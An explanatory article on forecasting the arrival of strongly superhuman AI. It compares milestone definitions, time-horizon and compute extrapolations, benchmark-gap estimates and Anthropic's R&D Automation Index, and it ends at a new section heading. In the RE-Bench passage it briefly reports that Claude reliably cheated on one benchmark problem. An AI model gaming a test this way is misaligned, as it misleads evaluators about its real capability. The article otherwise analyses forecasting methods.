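# Forecasting when strongly superhuman AI will arrive

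## What is being forecast, and how a date is calculated

Strongly superhuman AI would be much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Researchers also call it superintelligence or artificial superintelligence (ASI). As of late November 2026, no company has announced such a system. Forecasters mostly calculate an arrival date by estimating the capability gap between today's best systems and ASI, then dividing it by their estimate of how fast the leading laboratories are closing it.

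Such forecasts drew unusual attention in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's recent pace of progress was about twice its historical rate. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project group's forecast dates sharply earlier, with METR's estimate as the largest single reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then objected that they concern the automation of AI research and have no bearing on superintelligence. The dispute is partly about evidence, but a good deal of it is about what is being forecast.

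People were predicting dates long before anyone could measure a trend in capability. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human intellectually and could design still better machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based their forecasts on hardware. Moravec compared an estimate of the brain's computing power with the falling price of computation and expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), gave 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence.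 Both men were already dividing the remaining distance by the rate of progress, but they measured only computing power, which left open whether anyone would know how to use it.

### The milestones

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the most loosely defined of the terms in use. It means a system that can do roughly what a person can across cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, so a machine equal to one talented employee falls well short of ASI.

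*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines an ASI as an AI that exceeds the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice as much as the best professional exceeds the median one. It measures differences in research skill on a logarithmic scale. If the definition uses the same scale, then in a field where the best professional is worth ten median ones, an ASI would have to be worth a hundred of the best.

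Forecasters also predict dates for several earlier milestones, two of which concern building AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as existing once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which Lifland and colleagues take to include automating all white-collar work.

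The AC and SAR tests are about preference, so a company could pass either while its human staff were still useful to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a milder question of this type, which asked the company's own researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. For an Automated Coder, the answer would be all of the software engineers.

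Definitions have changed while their names stayed the same. The April 2025 definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) required it to do the best researcher's job thirty times faster, in thirty times as many copies. The short wording of November 2026 includes neither number, so SAR dates forecast in 2025 and 2026 do not strictly refer to the same event.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, has every interface a remote worker has, can carry out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own, and is cheap enough to run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood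 Research, turns this prediction into checkable conditions: the AI can automate AI research fully or almost fully, do nearly all the remote scientific work of any given company in most fields, and take over the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood would count the prediction as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of these things. Amodei's description is close to TED-AI. It requires more skill than the most capable humans have, but not by the wide margin that "strongly superhuman" implies.

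### A hard case

A system could beat every mathematician and programmer on problems with checkable answers and still be poor at long, messy work, meaning projects that run for weeks, involve other people and have no automatic test of success. Today's systems already tend toward this pattern. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* in late November 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The same month, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, agents succeeded on an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They managed 79% of the work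 of monitoring training runs and 25% of the work of writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users.

An exaggerated version of such a system, flawless at mathematics and code and still weak at everything messy, would fare like this:

| Milestone | Condition, in short | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Probably |
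| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI | Doubtful: choosing what to study is messy work |
| Human-level AI | Does about what a person can do across cognitive work | Disputed: far above people in some things, below them in others |
| Powerful AI | Beyond Nobel level in most fields, works alone for weeks | No, on the second condition |
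| TED-AI | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No |
| Strongly superhuman AI | Much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | No |

One forecaster could therefore say that the decisive event had happened while another said, of the same machine, that it was years away. The length of that gap depends on what happens between the milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder (the forerunner of the Automated Coder) in March 2027 and no further growth in training computation. On those assumptions, their median dates were July 2027 for SAR and April 2028 for ASI, thirteen months after the coder.

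That short interval depends on AI doing most of the research. If only humans improved the software, they estimated a median of 19 years for the step from SAR to an AI vastly better than any human researcher, and a further 95 years from there to ASI. The project replaced this model in December 2025, but the contrast still shows why the choice of milestone matters so much to a sceptic. Tadepalli notes that people who expect superintelligence to arrive late often accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that the automated researcher would quickly become expert at everything else.

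### Which event gets the date

Even with a fixed definition, a forecast can refer to different moments. In a November 2026 post, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists several that people conflate: when a system with given capabilities is developed, when it affects the physical world, when humans drop out of AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return), and when AI visibly takes over. A company might release a system months after training it, or never, and factories and hospitals would take longer still to change.

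The AI Futures Project forecasts when a company will develop a system internally, not when it will release it. This follows from the definitions of AC and SAR, which depend on whom the company would rather fire, something only the company knows. Companies already have models they have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR's assessment covered several unreleased Anthropic models, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. METR's regular chart includes only public models, so a forecaster who uses it to date internal development starts from a system weaker than the best one in existence. Outsiders may also learn late that a forecast came true. Redwood Research expects any verdict on Anthropic's prediction to be delayed if the strongest systems stay inside the companies.

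### The median and the most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Many readers took the title as the date by which the group expected superhuman AI. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

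The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. Forecasts of arrival are usually lopsided in this way because an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before tomorrow but could be decades away. *Takeoff Forecast* gave a median of April 2028 for ASI, with an 80% range from June 2027 to some time after 2100. That range starts ten months before the median and ends more than seventy years after it.

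By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all considered it likely that SAR would arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, so their medians for SAR fell before 2028. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so some of their medians for that milestone fell before 2028 and others fell later.

### Distance over rate

The basic calculation is

time left = distance / rate

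On some scales, forecasters can literally divide the remaining distance by the rate of progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic computes its own version, AECI. If the best system were 30 points short of a target and the top score rose by 15 points a year, the target would be two years away.

Other scales grow by multiplication. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% version. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, which puts hardware and software gains on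 one scale. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) to get 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold gain each year. At that pace, a system needing a thousand times today's effective compute would be three years away.

For a quantity that doubles at a steady pace, let H₀ be the current level, H* the target and T the doubling time. After a time t the level is H₀ × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to H* and solving for t gives

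t = log₂(H* / H₀) × T

The logarithm to base two counts the doublings between the two levels, and each doubling costs T.

As an example, take the 50% time horizon on software tasks. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so the figure is a lower bound. Let the target be one working year of 2,000 hours, a round number that agrees with the 167 hours METR (2026) counts as a working month. The ratio is 125, and log₂(125) is 6.97, or about seven doublings. The answer then depends on which doubling time one believes:

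| Doubling time | Basis | Time for the whole distance | Counted from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | about 20 months | January 2028 |
| 4 months | More recent readings | about 28 months | September 2028 |
| 196 days | METR's full series since 2019 | about 3.75 years | early 2030 |

The 89-day and 196-day figures come from METR's January update (2026), and the four-month figure comes from Newsroom America's account of METR's chart. The starting value is also out of date, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR evaluations with much longer tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours instead of 16, the calculated date would be only one doubling time earlier.

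An error in the doubling time changes the estimated time to the target proportionally, while an error in the distance changes it only logarithmically. If the target is set a hundred times too low, the forecast is early by fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. The target would have to rise from one working year to about 330 to delay the forecast based on an 89-day doubling time until early 2030 without changing the doubling time.

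### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Anyone who runs this calculation assumes that the scale measures the right thing. METR's tasks are self-contained software problems with clear success criteria, and METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons are also short for office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data that Google and OpenAI published about their staff's use of AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the systems handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He puts Mythos Preview at four hours on METR's benchmark at the same success rate.

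Starting from 16 minutes instead of four hours adds about four doublings, a delay of about sixteen months if each doubling takes four months. A forecast of early superintelligence could still be right despite that delay. Naam also argues that the workplace figure is growing much more slowly than the benchmark figure. Slower growth would weaken the forecast more, because every remaining doubling would take longer.

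The target is harder to justify than the starting point. The example uses a one-year horizon on software tasks as a proxy for strongly superhuman AI, but such a horizon would not meet any of the definitions above. It is also unclear what so long a horizon would mean. METR points out that most human projects lasting months require collaboration, while its tasks involve no exchange with a person. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none, and results on METR's tasks would not show which. One could also argue that a true AGI would have an infinite horizon, since it could do any task a human can, however long. With a constant doubling time, the formula then gives no date, so a forecaster has to choose a finite horizon as a proxy or assume that the doubling time shrinks.

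The calculation also assumes that multiplying task length by a given factor is equally hard at any length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises steadily with length elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the formula counts each as 3.3 doublings. The best systems are now well past the flat range, so the assumption may hold better for the remaining distance. But a doubling time fitted across that range may partly reflect how easy it was to cross.

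Finally, the rate has to hold, and in early 2026 it did not hold for even two months. On 14 January Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She allowed for a possible speed-up and chose 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By 5 March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative, with ten months of the year left.

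## How far today's systems are from the goal

Cotra's January forecast was wrong about the rate of progress. Errors about how far today's systems are from the goal are harder to catch, because no strongly superhuman AI exists to compare them with. Forecasters therefore choose something they can measure, estimate how much of it the goal would require, and subtract what the best systems already have. They have used computation, the length of tasks, the months needed to fix known shortcomings, points on a test of human abilities, and the share of research work that AI does. Most of these estimates only cover the distance to an earlier milestone, such as automated AI research or the abilities of an educated adult, so forecasters must estimate the remaining distance to strongly superhuman AI separately.

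### Computation

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, forecasts "transformative AI", software that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that a machine could match the brain with a broadly similar amount of computation, and tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a machine. The report measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

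She started from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to do what a human brain does. She raised it tenfold, expecting engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's. That gives the cost of running the system. For the much larger cost of training it she used six "anchors", three of which are easy to state:

- A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra adjusted this figure upward, since machines learn less from each example than children do.
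- If the system needs about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome holds bytes, training takes about 10³³ FLOP.
- If training has to repeat all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, it takes about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other three anchors assume a roughly brain-sized neural network and estimate the data it needs from the observed relation between network size and data. They differ in how long the system must act before it gets feedback, from seconds to years. If that time is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times more computation.

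Cotra weighted each anchor, giving half the total weight to the neural networks with short and medium feedback times. She then projected spending on the largest training run, the price of computation, and improvements in algorithms, which she expected to halve the required computation every two to three years. The forecast date is the year when the budget for the largest training run can first buy the required computation. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

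Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer little about one from a figure for the other. Cotra's assumptions about how quickly computing requirements would fall also proved inaccurate. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months.

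That error matters more than the choice of anchor. Epoch AI estimated that xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. If this effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, training runs would reach the genome figure around 2029 and the evolution figure around 2037. The dates are only eight years apart even though the evolution figure is a hundred million times larger.

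This doesn't show whether any of the targets is right. Training runs passed the unadjusted childhood figure of 10²⁴ by 2022 and produced nothing transformative, so at least that target was too low. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues more generally that inputs such as computation are only rough proxies for capability, and that forecasters still have to guess how much input it would take to match the world's best AI researchers.

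### Required task length

Time horizons let forecasters measure what a system can do without reference to the brain. The target is then the horizon at which a company could hand over its coding to AI.

It is very unclear how long that horizon must be. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated, in working time, the 80% horizon required for a superhuman coder, the forerunner of the Automated Coder. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months, with an 80% range from 16 hours to two years. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

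Much of Lifland's figure allows for what METR's tasks leave out. He thought six months would be enough if the tasks were the real mix of work at an AI company, timed against the best humans with strong incentives. He raised this to ten years for tasks like METR's because a system can do well on them without the other skills an engineer needs. The 80% success rate is also a judgement. He put the right threshold somewhat below 50% for an AI as well-rounded as the human workforce. Current systems are much more uneven, which suggested a threshold of 90% or more. He settled on 80% partly because METR publishes results at that level.

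The table starts at four hours, Naam's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, and the first doubling takes four months. The last column uses an alternative from Lifland and Jurkovic's model, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 4 hours | Time at a steady 4 months each | Time if doublings speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Jurkovic, low end) | 2 | 8 months | 8 months |
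| 1 month (Lifland, low end) | 5.4 | 22 months | 17 months |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic, central) | 6 | 24 months | 19 months |
| 2 years (Jurkovic, high end) | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 10 years (Lifland, central) | 12.3 | 49 months | 29 months |
| 1,200 years (Lifland, high end) | 19.2 | 77 months | 35 months |

With steady doublings, the two central estimates are about two years apart. If the doublings speed up, the estimates are only ten months apart, and even 1,200 years adds only another six months to Lifland's central case. The times in the last column can never exceed 40 months, because if the first doubling takes T and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 10T.

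That ceiling fits the idea that a true AGI's horizon would be infinite. For people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to be a smaller step than going from one day to two. Someone who can plan, notice mistakes and recover from them over a year can probably do so over two. An AI with the same skills might no longer fail tasks because of their length, in which case no finite horizon would mark the arrival of the Automated Coder. Lifland gave a 45% chance that horizon growth would speed up in this way, and Jurkovic gave 40%. Both put most of the rest on steady doubling.

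A finite horizon could also be insufficient because task length isn't what limits the system. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. A system's horizon on the first sort of task could grow for years without the system becoming any good at the second.

### Benchmarks plus gaps

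Lifland put more weight on a method that treats such shortcomings separately. The forecaster picks a test on which AI will soon reach the top score, lists the gaps between doing well on the test and doing the real job, and estimates how many months each gap will take to close. Lifland and Jurkovic used this method in the forecast behind *AI 2027*.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems, such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. A score of 0 matches the starting solution, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025 the best AI result, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with several attempts allowed, was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic excluded two of the seven problems, one because a model could succeed by luck and one because Claude reliably cheated on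 it. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would average, at no more than human cost. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reaches that level in 2026.

Then came the gaps. These are their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, beside those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch:

| What RE-Bench leaves out | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
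|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks (about a month of human work) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases (over 500,000 lines) | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed (30 times faster, 30 times as many copies) | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
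| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums of the medians somewhat underestimate the whole distance. Any of these gaps could be many times its median but none can be less than zero, so the median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians. For instance, Lifland's 80% range for working without feedback runs from 0.8 to 45 months.

He reached that range through a chain of guesses. He started by guessing that taking away a model's chance to make many attempts and keep the best would set it back by 1 to 18 months of progress. That would cover only 5% to 50% of the difference between RE-Bench and work that is very hard to check, so he multiplied by 2 to 10. He then guessed that closing the earlier gaps would already have done 50% to 90% of the work, so he multiplied by 10% to 50%. Jurkovic instead started from METR's data, in which models performed on messier tasks at the level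 they had reached on tidier ones 7 to 15 months earlier. He expected part of that lag to disappear as models learned to handle long projects, and settled on three months. FutureSearch's forecasters considered the conflicting and changing wishes of the people an engineer works for, and estimated 18 months.

Stating the guesses one by one seems right, since a critic can then dispute "three months for large codebases" without disputing the rest. But shortcomings end up on the list because nobody measures them well, and companies improve fastest at what they can measure. A forecaster who assumes that the gaps will close as fast as benchmark scores improve will therefore tend to expect the goal too soon. Lifland had noticed signs of this problem himself. Progress on easily checked tasks kept surprising him, while the effect on real work was smaller than he would have expected.

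More than a year later, the bias matters more because AI can now do so much of what the tests measure. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A forecaster who starts from tests like that now has to estimate almost all of the remaining time from the gaps between passing the tests and reaching the goal.

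It is also unclear which pace of progress to assume for the remaining gaps. If METR's November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic applied to every gap, and the 2024 pace was the normal one, Lifland's 42.5 months would shrink to about 21. But Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* notes METR's caution that the index behind its estimate covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. A doubling on that index is least likely to apply to the gap for work without clear feedback. That gap also still appears to be large, since METR's staff found nothing useful among the evaluations they had models design.

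### A checklist of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (October 2025), defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind many modern IQ tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

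| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, until early 2029.

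That date deserves little trust because three of the ten abilities did not improve at all, and one of them, storing new long-term memories, stayed at zero. Current language models can work with a great deal of text during one task, but that is different from a new employee's ability to learn from each week's work and carry it into the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for storing memories would still be impaired by what is in effect amnesia. An average is useful when strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If a job needs all of them, the lowest score matters most, and GPT-5 had made no progress on its lowest score.

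The scale also can't measure how far today's systems are from strongly superhuman AI, which lies entirely beyond 100%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later system that helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis would get the same ten points. The published scores stop at GPT-5, so they predate all the models of 2026.

### The share of research work that AI does

Researchers can also look at how much of the work of AI research is done by AI, rather than testing models. Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. Its entries are too vague for AI research. One is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company, from watching training runs to deciding which experiment to scale up, and proposed a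 scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI had taken over each one.

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to itself and called the result the R&D Automation Index. The shares below are for August, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports them, with the split between the lower levels following by subtraction:

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None in any measured area |
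| AL4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| AL3, collaborates | Large parts, under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, occasional help, or speeding up parts of the work | Less than 10% |

In February, the share at AL4 was under 1%. The word "drives" in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* is stronger than the index supports, because at AL4 a person still checks and corrects what Claude produces.

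The remaining distance depends on which milestone a forecaster cares about. For an Automated Coder, a high AL4 share in programming might be close to enough, since the company could be very reluctant to give up such a system even while people still supervised it. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be preferable to the best human researchers, so AL5 seems the closer equivalent. The index for AL5 was zero in both February and August.

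Even for AL4, two readings six months apart are not enough to establish a trend. A straight line through them reaches 90% in about December 2027. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The simplest S-curve through the same points reaches 90% in February 2027. The true starting value was below 1%, which would make the S-curve even steeper.

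Anthropic had its own Claude models read internal records, including Slack messages, and judge how much of each piece of work AI had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the weaknesses the company acknowledged, along with the lack of any standard method. If Claude tends to overrate its own share of the work, the index is too high. A constant bias would matter less for the trend, but part of the increase could be an artefact if newer models did the later ratings or people began to document their work differently.

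Surveying staff is the obvious alternative, but it has its own problems. METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic that relied on a survey of employees about their use of the models, and concluded that the results provided little evidence. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

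AI's share of the work can also overstate its importance. When AI makes a type of experiment easier to run, a company will run many more of them, so AI's share rises even if people still make every decision that determines how good the next model is. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR's November findings concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Diario Popular also reports that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, with signs that autonomous contributions may soon matter more.

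One could also object that 100% automation is the wrong threshold. METR faulted the February report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it. Epoch AI adds that nobody knows which tasks would have to be automated to set off a runaway acceleration. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems that can share results in other ways have little need to write each other summary memos. So the index may overstate the distance to large effects and understate the distance to full automation. It is still the most direct of the five measures, because it concerns the job itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and said that this evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.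 Even with these faults, a regularly published index would help with that problem.

### Asking specialists what fraction is done

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gauged progress without using a technical unit. For years he asked experienced AI researchers he met what fraction of the way to human-level ability their own subfield had come in the past twenty years. Most said 5% to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up.

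If twenty years of progress covered a fraction f of the distance to human-level AI, the rest would take 20 × (1 − f) / f years at the same pace. That is 180 years if f is 10% and 380 years if f is 5%, so Hanson concluded in 2012 that human-level AI was two to four centuries away. The method is attractive because it measures distance and rate in the same unit, and because specialists know their own field better than they know AI as a whole.

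The specialists' estimates have aged badly. One of the higher ones was that natural language processing had come 20% of the way in twenty years, which implied another eighty years if progress continued at the same pace. About thirteen years later, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the checklist of Hendrycks and colleagues. The specialists may have described the past twenty years accurately, but they could not foresee that a single technique, large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, would soon replace the methods of many subfields at once.

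### Whether the goal recedes

Hanson's respondents overestimated the distance to the goal. A well-known objection to short forecasts is that people normally underestimate it, because they can't see the whole of a problem until they have solved part of it.

*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog essay, uses self-driving cars as its main example of how each success reveals more of the problem. Engineers can't learn how a car copes with rubbish blowing across the road until it can stay in its lane, and it won't drive enough miles to meet many fire engines until it can cope with the rubbish. Nobody had planned for pranksters who disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, or for the car that drove into wet concrete. Similarly, cancer researchers learned that "cancer" is many diseases when drugs that worked in one patient failed in another.

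People once assumed that a computer would have to think to play chess, but programmers built strong chess machines using search. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a companion essay, attributes this kind of mistake to the habit of replacing the ability we care about with a test that is easy to mark. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that a practising lawyer needs. Such tests involve little context and have clear right answers, which makes them convenient for examiners but also unusually easy for machines.

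The objection can be put into the distance formula. Suppose that every month of apparent distance covered reveals r months that nobody had counted, and that those hide further ones in the same proportion. A visible distance D then becomes

D × (1 + r + r² + …) = D / (1 − r)

If the goal recedes half as fast as systems approach it (r = 0.5), an estimate of three years becomes six. If r is 1 or more, the goal recedes at least as fast as systems approach it.

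Forecasters who add up gaps make some allowance for gaps they haven't listed. "Anything not on the list" makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's, and those percentages are their values of r. Someone who thinks AI research is like driving would want a much higher value. I know of no way to determine r from the data in advance. The best evidence would come from comparing a list of gaps made some years ago with what turned out to be missing from it.

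The milestones proposed in 2023 offer a rough test of that kind, with mixed results. An essay on milestones that year judged only two of its own proposals free of obvious flaws: acing the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. By 2026, AI mathematics is far beyond the level of the Putnam. AI has also written new theorems in several fields, another milestone on the list, which was supposed to show that the missing creative insight had arrived. Yet METR still finds that AI can't make the most important research contributions alone. AI passed both tests quickly, as the objection predicts, and still falls short of the goal. But the gap is much smaller than in 2023, when *The AI Progress Paradox* put general AI on a timescale of decades and doubted that scaling up language models would lead there.

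People who expect AI soon concede much of this. They accept that the goal recedes when it is as broad and vague as "intelligence", or when unexpected situations keep arising, but they argue that automating AI research is a narrower goal. Several thousand people already do the job every day, and a company can list its tasks. Most of the work takes place on computers, where mistakes do little harm and a failed experiment can be rerun within an hour. A hidden weakness should therefore show up in weeks, whereas a robot car might drive for years before one appeared. The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are defined by what a company would rather keep, so people can use these definitions without agreeing on what intelligence is.

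The reply seems strong for coding. It is weaker for choosing research directions, where no test catches a bad decision and its effects may take months to appear. Researchers' work also changes as AI takes over parts of it. The essay on milestones illustrates this with open-source software projects' lists of requested improvements. Once AI can handle the easy requests, it clears them, so the share of open requests it can solve stays near zero however good it gets. Researchers at an AI company similarly move to work their models can't yet do, some of which was on nobody's task list the year before. Epoch AI also allows that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a list of today's tasks would miss.

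Choosing a narrower target, such as automated research, does not reduce how far today's systems are from strongly superhuman AI. Such AI has to be much better than the best humans at running a clinical trial, negotiating a treaty or teaching a child to read. In most such work, mistakes have serious consequences, feedback is slow, and nobody keeps records as detailed as Anthropic's. Forecasters who expect strongly superhuman AI soon after automated research are counting on the automated researchers to quickly find whatever is still missing, including things no human has noticed yet.

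## How fast the leading systems are improving

Measuring the rate of progress requires one scale for both old and new systems, which ordinary benchmarks don't provide. Early models score near zero on a hard benchmark, later ones score near 100%, and then people switch to a harder test whose scores aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* uses speech recognition as an example. Someone who followed those scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores of 2015, but would have learned nothing about reading comprehension, which began improving rapidly after 2016. Forecasters mostly rely on two attempts to solve this problem, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

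### How METR measures a time horizon

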